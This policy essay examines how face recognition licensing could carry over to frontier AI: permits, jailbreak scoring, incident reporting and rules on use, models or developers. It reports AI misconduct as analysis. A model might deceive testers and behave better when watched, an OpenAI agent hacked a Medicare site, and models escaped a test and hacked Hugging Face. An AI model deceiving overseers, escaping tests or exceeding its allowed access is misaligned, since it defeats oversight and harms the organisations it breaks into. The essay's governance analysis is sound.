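Use-by-use licensing could carry over to frontier AI as a way to give trusted organizations a more powerful version than the public gets. It can't govern the public version because there are too many users to approve. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If an official needed only one hour to approve each user, approving 200 million users would take 200 million hours, or about a year's work for 100,000 people.

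A regulator could save work by approving types of use instead of individual users, as the proposed face recognition office would approve "retail stores" before looking at any particular store. That works when the types are few and stable, like shops, airports and police stations, which all existed before face recognition. But users of a general-purpose model keep finding new uses for it, so a list written before the release would soon be out of date.

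The June executive order avoids the problem by testing for only one ability, hacking. This makes the government's job manageable, but the test would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Testing a model that people will try to misuse

The supermarket vendor's test of 300 million comparisons works because shoppers don't try to be mistaken for shoplifters, so a large test resembles ordinary use. A large test of a frontier model resembles its actual use less closely, because people who want to misuse the model search for requests that its testers missed.

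Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If the rate were exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 attempts would raise the chance to 95%. These figures overstate the danger of this technique, because Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice so many attempts. But the 99% rate applies only to a technique the company already knows about.

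Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every bypass, or "jailbreak." A permit that required perfect resistance would stop all frontier releases, so a regulator needs some way to decide which jailbreaks matter. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools;
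- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone can find or obtain it.

A regulator could use scores like these to announce in advance how much risk is too much for a frontier model, much as it can use an error threshold for face recognition. The draft doesn't yet give a score at which a model must come off the market. Someone other than the developers should probably set that limit, because developers would save money if it were lenient and could hurt their competitors by making it strict.

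The FRONTIER Act uses a broader test, requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. New Zealand applies a similar test to businesses that use face recognition, but the benefits and risks are easier to estimate for a supermarket. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives. It would pass easily if its developer expected it to save 10,000 lives by speeding up medical research. Many people would still refuse the gamble, and both estimates would be little better than guesses. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by also setting a maximum risk that applies regardless of the benefits.

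A frontier model might also deliberately mislead its testers, which a face recognition algorithm can't do. The FRONTIER Act's drafters evidently considered this possible, since the Act requires developers to report cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. An auditor would have to allow for the possibility that a model behaves better during the test than afterwards.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

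The face recognition proposal would save time by comparing each new product with similar ones already approved. Anthropic made a similar comparison to defend Fable, arguing that the reported technique revealed nothing that older models couldn't do.

That argument was sensible for one jailbreak, but it can't justify releasing a model whose abilities are new. When Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April, the concern was that it could find and exploit software flaws in ways earlier models could not. An office that had approved those earlier models would have learned little from them about the hazards of the new one.

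Repeated comparison can also let risk build up. If a regulator accepts each model because it is only 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor will be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, since 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. It counts a model's help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if that help isn't otherwise publicly available. Each time somebody publishes a more capable model, the next developer can say that its own model adds less to what is already available.

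### Reporting what goes wrong

Error reporting carries over more easily than any other part of a face recognition license, because a regulator can require it without deciding what a model is for. Lawmakers also agree on it most, since California, the EU and the FRONTIER Act all require reports of serious incidents.

Rules for frontier AI still have to define an incident. In Foodstuffs' supermarket trial of face recognition, the company counted one misidentification and a consumer group counted five. A term like "loss of control" leaves developers even more room for interpretation. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the Great American AI Act draft left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which the state laws include. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does include such deception, along with the theft of a model.

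A regulator of frontier AI also can't wait for enough disasters to calculate a rate. If each of five companies had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the regulator would expect about one every 20 years. It would have to learn from near misses, such as a stolen password that nobody used or an agent that got out of its test environment and did no damage. Companies can easily keep such events to themselves.

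Employees are often the only people who can reveal problems at a frontier developer. California's law protects frontier developers' employees who report serious dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

Reports are useful only if someone can act on them. The face recognition office could recall a faulty system, and developers can even more quickly withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, as Anthropic did in June. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*). Developers can't do this to copies of an open-weight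 model that other people have already downloaded.

### What a permit can cover before release

During training, a face recognition network only learns to compare faces, but a frontier model may be dangerous before it is released. Someone could steal it, it could break into outside computers during a test, or its developer could use it to build a more capable successor. A permit for release would come too late to prevent any of these.

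The FDA doesn't wait for a finished product either. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the agency its plans, and the agency has 30 days to object. A frontier regulator could also give permission in stages:

| Before the developer | It would have to show |
|---|---|
| Starts a large training run | That thieves can't easily copy the model, and that someone will test it at set intervals |
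| Lets its own staff use the model | What the model can do, which systems it can reach and who supervises it |
| Gives it to trusted partners | Who they are and what they will use it for |
| Releases it to the public | That the safeguards work against people trying to get around them |

Only the third row closely resembles a use-case license. The first row covers the developer's precautions, because nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. That uncertainty limits the assurance a training permit can give, and it is why the tests during training matter.

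Proposals in Congress cover some of these stages. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, and would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft goes further, placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies' own staff use them. The draft would also let CAISI require a company to limit how quickly its models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could prohibit AI research done entirely by AI.

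Some people in the industry want rules of this sort. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A more modest proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

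Violations inside an AI company would be harder to see than violations in a shop. Nobody outside the company is likely to notice that its researchers have given an untested model access to the internet. A regulator would need inspectors in the building, automatic records or employees willing to talk. It would at least have few buildings to inspect, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs.

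### Objections and replies

Permits may protect companies that already lead the market. A large developer can pay for auditors and spend months on an application, but a new competitor may run out of money first. Trusted partners also gain an advantage, since those in OpenAI's preview had GPT-5.6 about two weeks before their rivals.

The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this objection by putting its heaviest duties on the largest spenders. But a small company might find a cheaper way to train a dangerous model. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that under the Great American AI Act draft, a developer with less than $50 million in revenue would not have counted as a frontier developer. The July bill closed that gap for its basic duties, and its emergency orders apply to frontier developers of any size. This is a reasonable compromise, though it still relies mostly on small developers to report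 their own problems.

Critics worry more about political favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party early access to a new model before an election, or who delays one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family has invested in the competitor. There is no evidence that either has happened. But when the government took Fable offline, it was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had called a "supply-chain risk." Because the standard is secret, it is impossible to check whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

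A statute could make such abuse harder. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to put the reasons for an emergency order in writing and state what the developer must do to end it. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding.

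These limits concern procedure more than speed. One order of each kind could keep a model off the market for 135 days, while the controls on Fable lasted 18 days. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but a president might still use export controls and give a different reason.

Whoever has the power also needs people who can judge the evidence. The Washington Examiner article defends private auditors on the ground that the government can't simply run the necessary tests, because they don't exist yet. Fathom, a group that supports private verification, argues that competing auditors would improve their methods faster than a test written into law would improve, and that the government could revoke the license of any auditor whose work proved unreliable.

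Competition could also make auditors more lenient, because developers would choose them and would probably prefer the ones that found fewer problems. To guard against this, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors are still independent. NIST avoids this problem in face recognition by running the same public tests on every vendor's software. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would be closer to NIST's approach, but most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be mid-2028 at the earliest.

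Technical skill alone would not have settled the dispute in June. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. If CAISI's experts were satisfied with the old safeguards before June 12, the department either overruled them or did not consult them. A good licensing law would require the official who makes the decision to publish the experts' advice and explain any departure from it.

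Foreign open-weight models are the hardest problem. Moonshot AI has usually let anyone download its Kimi models, and in Anthropic's tests Kimi K2.7 could do everything that had alarmed the government about Fable. During the 18 days when Americans couldn't use Fable, an attacker could have used Kimi for the same task. Biometric Update reports that a 2025 bill would have banned the release of untested models, including open-source ones, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A Chinese developer with no property in the United States could ignore that penalty as easily as Clearview has ignored its European fines.

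A permit can still be worthwhile if the best models are well ahead of the ones anyone can download. The government can then use the delay to let defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers get a comparable model, which is one purpose of the trusted partners in the June order. Thirty days is enough to fix a known flaw in a web browser but far too short to replace the old control systems in a water plant. A permit also protects against dangers that don't depend on what other countries publish, such as a developer losing control of its own model. But blocking an ability that people can already download burdens honest users and brings almost none of the benefit of a ban.

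## For which other AI capabilities does the precedent hold?

Instead of regulating particular uses of AI, lawmakers could require permits for frontier models, regulate the companies that develop them, or ban a technology completely. All these approaches have serious advocates, and experience with face recognition supports some of their arguments better than others.

### Regulate the use

If someone attacks a neighbor with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and leaves the hammer's maker alone. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that governments should treat AI the same way. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Perault argues that rules on how to build models would hurt startups most, because large companies can afford dozens of lawyers, and wouldn't affect whether a fraudster goes to prison. Perault wants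 governments to enforce existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices instead, and perhaps train prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, adds that a model's creator can't ensure that nobody misuses it, any more than a web browser's developer could. A February 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum also favored rules on use, because models are so easy to copy. Face recognition supports this argument, because customers in Portland can sue a shop that scans their faces even though anyone can download the software.

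Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes rules on use from rules on conduct in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. A conduct rule forbids an act, such as fraud, whatever tools a person uses to commit it. A use rule can forbid doing something with AI that is legal without it. Ball's example is the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, under which a manager may guess from an employee's appearance that they are sad but may not ask an AI system to do so. Ball favors conduct rules, and most of Perault's recommendations also concern conduct.

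Bans on face recognition are use rules by this definition, because a guard may legally recognize a shoplifter from memory. But a guard can remember only a limited number of faces, while software can compare 20,000 visitors a day with a watchlist of 500. Automation can turn a harmless act into a harmful one by applying it to everybody, which is a good reason to have some use rules. It also means that we can learn little from face recognition bans about relying on conduct rules alone.

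Many governments have written rules about how AI is used, but these often have little force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. The prohibitions covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm." Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule that made developers evaluate their models.

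These governments can't easily regulate developers based in other countries, so their choice of use rules doesn't show that they think such rules work best. But the pattern is similar in American states, where most AI bills don't regulate how companies build their systems, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank.

### Regulate the model

Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants Britain to add safety requirements for the most powerful models to its existing rules on use. Road safety law likewise covers both how people drive and what cars must have, such as seat belts. Some dangers depend on choices that only the developer can make. If the government wants models to resist jailbreaks, for example, it makes more sense to ask a handful of developers than thousands of businesses that use the models but can't fix them.

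General-purpose models also have too many uses to regulate one at a time. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians that nobody could count all the uses of ChatGPT and that some of the more extreme risks "irreducibly, come from the model," according to openparliament.ca. Advocates of model-level rules want to act before release because acting afterwards may be too late. The history of face recognition supports this argument, since researchers kept using copies of Microsoft's collection of celebrity photos after the company withdrew it in 2019.

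An article in Fortune (2026) objects that a test before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool the model might use, including some that may not exist yet, and every setting it might work in. The article recommends continuous evaluation in the real world instead. That works if the developer can still change the model, but not for copies on other people's computers. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that developers should therefore have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they release a model's weights.

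The law also has to specify which models it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) depart from a general preference for conduct rules and criticize laws that apply above a threshold of training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and math because it spent longer on each problem before answering. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

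A law could instead apply to models that show a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive people, but this would give developers a reason not to look for such properties.

### Regulate the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. Companies change more slowly than their models, and generalist lawmakers can understand a spending threshold more easily than a technical one. Some risks also have little to do with any particular model, such as a company failing to protect a secret training method, hiring a saboteur or quietly abolishing its safety checks.

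They compare AI developers with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. This directly challenges the idea of modeling AI regulation on the FDA, as Learned-Miller and colleagues proposed for face recognition. Face recognition falls between drugs and banking, because the software in a shop may stay the same while the staff fill the watchlist with blurred photos, as Rite Aid's employees did.

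Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly exclude face recognition from their proposal for frontier developers, along with other narrow systems that perform one task, such as processing insurance claims. They also accept that some rules on use may be necessary, so a government could adopt their proposal and still ban face recognition in supermarkets. Many people who seem to disagree about whether to regulate uses, models or developers are thinking of different technologies.

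A spending threshold misses a small company with a dangerous specialized model, and it has little effect on developers abroad. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that even skeptical observers considered about as good as the best public models from early 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*. An American law could threaten Moonshot's business in the United States, but it couldn't make the company follow American security procedures in China.

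### Ban the technology completely

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, have called for a complete ban on face recognition since 2018. They argue that limits on use won't last. Faces are hard to hide or change, governments and companies already hold huge collections of named photos, and cameras are everywhere, so after the first use, each further one costs little to add. Convenient uses get people accustomed to the technology and create companies that lobby for more. They also doubt that consent can protect people, because people who agree to a scan can't foresee what others will do with the template, and everyone loses some anonymity as scanning spreads.

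In Danish football, permission to use face recognition grew from one club to the whole top division in six years, but the regulator refused to extend it to the second division. Bans can also weaken, as they did in Virginia and New Orleans.

A complete ban makes sense if nearly every use of a tool is harmful, which is why lawmakers could ban apps that make sexual deepfakes without banning image models. A complete ban is much harder to justify for a technology with popular uses. Even the strictest face recognition laws let people unlock their own phones with their faces. Banning a general-purpose model because it can help a hacker would also take it away from engineers who use it to fix software.

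### A test for other capabilities

The record of face recognition suggests five questions to ask before copying its rules:

- Can authorities identify the deployer? A supermarket has an address, while the face search site PimEyes has had owners in several countries.
- Can anyone see the use? Madison Square Garden revealed its system when staff turned people away, but Austin's police searches came to light only because a reporter obtained emails.
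- Does the harm add up case by case, or could one event cause most of it?
- Can anyone undo the harm? A shop can delete a template and compensate a customer, but nobody can recall a virus.
- Did a person choose the use? The detectives in Austin knew that they were asking for a face recognition search.

The question about how harm adds up matters most, because it determines how many violations a rule can miss and still work. Suppose 1,000 shops each wrongly accuse ten customers a year. If a rule stops 95% of violations, and the remaining shops are typical, false accusations fall from 10,000 to 500, so the rule works very well despite the violations it misses.

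Now suppose that people make an average of ten attempts a year to cause a catastrophe, and that each would succeed if nobody stopped it. A rule that stops 95% of them leaves an average of 0.5 successful attempts a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a year without any is e^−0.5, or about 61%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − e^−0.5 ≈ 39% a year.

| Share of violations stopped | False accusations left | Yearly chance of a catastrophe |
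|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 500 | 39% |
| 99% | 100 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1% |

The rule is still worth having, because without it a catastrophe would be almost certain every year. But the rule would only delay the first one. Even with it, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is 1 − e^−5, or more than 99%.

Real rules against catastrophes may stop fewer of the most capable attackers than this example suggests, because rules tend to stop casual offenders first. But the risk is probably also lower to begin with, since most attempts at something difficult fail anyway. If only one attempt in 100 would succeed without a rule, stopping 95% of attempts in the same example brings the yearly chance of a catastrophe down to about 0.5%. Making attacks harder to carry out can therefore reduce the risk as much as a stricter prohibition.

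The next table applies the five questions to other capabilities and includes shops for comparison. The answers are judgments about typical cases, and each has exceptions.

| Capability | Identifiable deployer? | Visible use? | How harm arises | Can it be undone? | Chosen by a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in shops | Yes | Sometimes | Case by case | Mostly | Yes |
| Automated hiring | Yes | Only with records | Case by case | Partly | Yes |
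| Voice cloning for fraud | Seldom | Often, but too late | Case by case | Sometimes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Seldom | Often | Both ways | Sometimes | Usually |
| Biological design for weapons | Seldom | Hardly | Possibly one event | No | Yes |
| Misbehaving agents | Usually | In the agent's logs | Both ways | Sometimes | No |

### Automated hiring

Of these capabilities, automated hiring is the most like face recognition in shops. An employer has an address, decides to use the software and rejects applicants one at a time. A court can order compensation for discrimination, although it can't restore the years applicants might have spent in a better job.

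Rejected job applicants usually can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision. New York City tried to solve this with a law it began enforcing in 2023. Employers that use certain hiring software must have it audited for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices. The rest may have broken the law or decided that it didn't apply to their software. Outsiders can't tell which, because the law largely lets employers decide whether it applies.

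Records would help detect discrimination more than notices would. Suppose hiring software passes 30% of men and 20% of women to interviews. An inspector with 10,000 records can see this difference, which no single applicant can. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, and US regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, since the applicants' qualifications may differ, but it gives the inspector a reason to investigate. A program that stores every score is easier to check this way than a manager who relies on first impressions.

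The law must also define the use narrowly. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025 that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions with a "material impact" on someone's access to a job. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. So might an employer that asked a chatbot to help draft the job description.

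A better rule would cover software that scores, ranks or rejects applicants. Erie County's face recognition law succeeds because it similarly names a step that a shop can recognize, turning a face into a template. But a manager could still paste applications into a general-purpose chatbot and ask which look best. An inspector would find no contract with a hiring software company, so the rule would work better against large employers with formal systems than against individual managers.

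### Voice cloning

A fraudster can imitate someone's voice from a short recording, call their parents and ask for money. The parents may soon realize the call was fake, but they rarely know who made it. Fraud is already a crime, so a separate ban on using AI for it would help mainly if prosecutors struggled to apply existing fraud law.

Political calls have the same problem. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully.

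Phone companies can block suspicious calls, banks can delay unusual transfers, and voice cloning services can require proof that the speaker agreed. These businesses are easy to identify, like the hosts and payment companies behind sexual deepfake sites. Somebody who runs an open model at home can avoid the voice cloning services' checks, but a bank can still stop the money from leaving the account. If banks prevent 95% of the losses, most potential victims are safe, and a family that still loses its savings can sometimes get a refund.

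### Cyberattacks

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Attackers combine hacking software, originally designed to help companies test their own defenses, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes Artex as the hacking tool getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

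A ban on using AI for hacking would do little, because hacking is already a crime and many attackers are anonymous or live abroad. Companies' own testers also have legal and useful purposes for the same tools. Commercial developers can close attackers' accounts and pursue resellers, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer.

Governments can more easily regulate the victims. According to the NCSC, the agents aren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and organizations could have prevented nearly everything it has seen by following standard security practice. A regulator can find a hospital or a bank as easily as a supermarket. It can require them to install updates promptly and keep unnecessary systems off the internet, and can inspect whether they have done so. Such a rule also protects against human hackers, and it works whatever model the attacker uses.

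The harm from ordinary break-ins adds up case by case, so a security rule that prevented 95% of them would be excellent. But an attack on a power grid or water supply could do more damage in one day than thousands of ordinary break-ins. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described at a US Senate hearing in the fall of 2026 how an AI model had guided attackers into a water facility's control network. The attackers then launched more than 2,800 attacks on login credentials. The NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

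The models are also getting better at hacking. Two of them recently solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, one with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC responded on December 1 by urging organizations to reassess their risk. A week earlier, it had said that AI attack tools are noisy and so easy to detect, but that future versions might be stealthier.

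Security rules can't quickly protect old control systems that take years to replace. This also justifies some restriction on access to the most capable hacking models before release, for as long as open models remain less capable.

### Biological design

Scientists use AI to design proteins and DNA for medicines and other useful products, but someone might be able to use similar tools to make a dangerous virus. Ritchie argues that it is easier to make a deadly virus than to stop one, because an attacker whose virus fails can try again, while people who get a failed vaccine may already be infected. Fining or imprisoning the attacker afterwards would not end the epidemic.

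A use rule can still govern legitimate laboratories. They have addresses, grants, staff and reputations to lose, and they can follow conditions on what they design and who may see the results. The same rule does little to restrain someone who works in secret, because no customer or passerby would notice a design on a private computer, and a government can't wait for repeated violations to reveal a pattern.

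An attacker usually needs physical DNA as well as a design, and many laboratories order it from specialized companies. These companies can check orders for dangerous sequences, which makes them a possible chokepoint. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that existing screening software often failed to recognize them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

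If attackers made ten catastrophic attempts a year and screening had a 97% chance of stopping each one, the yearly chance of at least one success would be 26%, on the earlier assumption that every attempt that gets past screening succeeds. That assumption is much too pessimistic here, because growing and spreading a virus takes skills that most attackers lack, and a toxin can't spread from person to person. But it would be closer to the truth if AI taught attackers those skills. 葉 reports that Mindgard, a British security company, got Kimi K3 to produce dangerous information about subjects including biological weapons, though the information may not have been enough to make one.

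This is a strong case for testing models before release, but laws on frontier AI may apply to the wrong ones. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion units of DNA. By a common rule of thumb, training it took about

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

or 2% of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Nor is it a general-purpose model. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants, but anyone who downloads the model can try to train it on them.

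Biological design models thus have a narrow purpose, like face recognition software, but could lead to a single catastrophic event. Regulating only how narrow systems are used would leave a gap, and so would regulating only developers with billion-dollar budgets. Governments would need separate rules for biological models that meet some test of danger, whatever their size, and rules for companies that make DNA.

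### Misbehaving agents

All the rules discussed so far assume that somebody decides to do the prohibited thing, but an AI agent can do it while carrying out a harmless instruction.

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government documents. The agent was an internal one researching medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information.

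It is unclear whom a use rule would bind. Researching medical spending is an ordinary use, and nothing indicates that the person who assigned it wanted the agent to hack anything. The agent isn't a legal person, so a court can't fine it. That leaves OpenAI, which developed and ran the agent but didn't choose this use the way a supermarket chooses to scan its customers' faces.

American law has the same difficulty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who "knowingly" or "intentionally" access a computer without permission. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, said it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company behind it. Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thought the department could still act against a company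 that had tested its agents recklessly. The title of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) indicates that others are less hesitant.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make both operators and developers liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to 葉, their bill would hold operators responsible if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be responsible if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

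The test for operators resembles a use rule and probably wouldn't cover the Medicare breach, because OpenAI seems to have learned of it only weeks later. The test for developers fits this case better. Any frontier developer should know by now that its agents can hack, so a court would mostly have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. OpenAI would have to explain why it gave an agent internet access without the usual safeguards.

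Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies are involved. Suppose a travel agency builds an agent on another company's model, and a customer asks it to find a cheap flight. If the agent breaks into an airline's computer to get a discount, the customer has done nothing wrong. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* proposes dividing responsibility by who made the relevant choices. The developer trained the model, the travel agency decided what the agent could access, and the customer would be responsible only for deliberate misuse. The principle is fair, but a court would need detailed records to apply it. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, expects responsibility to become even harder to assign as agents work for many people at once or follow vague instructions.

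Rules on use can also miss incidents that happen before a model is released. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member writing in *Helen Toner*, calls this a huge blind spot in AI policy. No customer was using the models, so a law that applied only to customers would not have covered the incident.

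Companies that run large numbers of agents are usually easy to find, an advantage for regulation that agents share with face recognition in shops. A law can require these companies to restrict what their agents can access, record what the agents do and report break-ins, without requiring proof of intent. The deadline for reporting also matters. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, during a review of billions of earlier runs, but it did not email the agency responsible until September 10, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the following afternoon.
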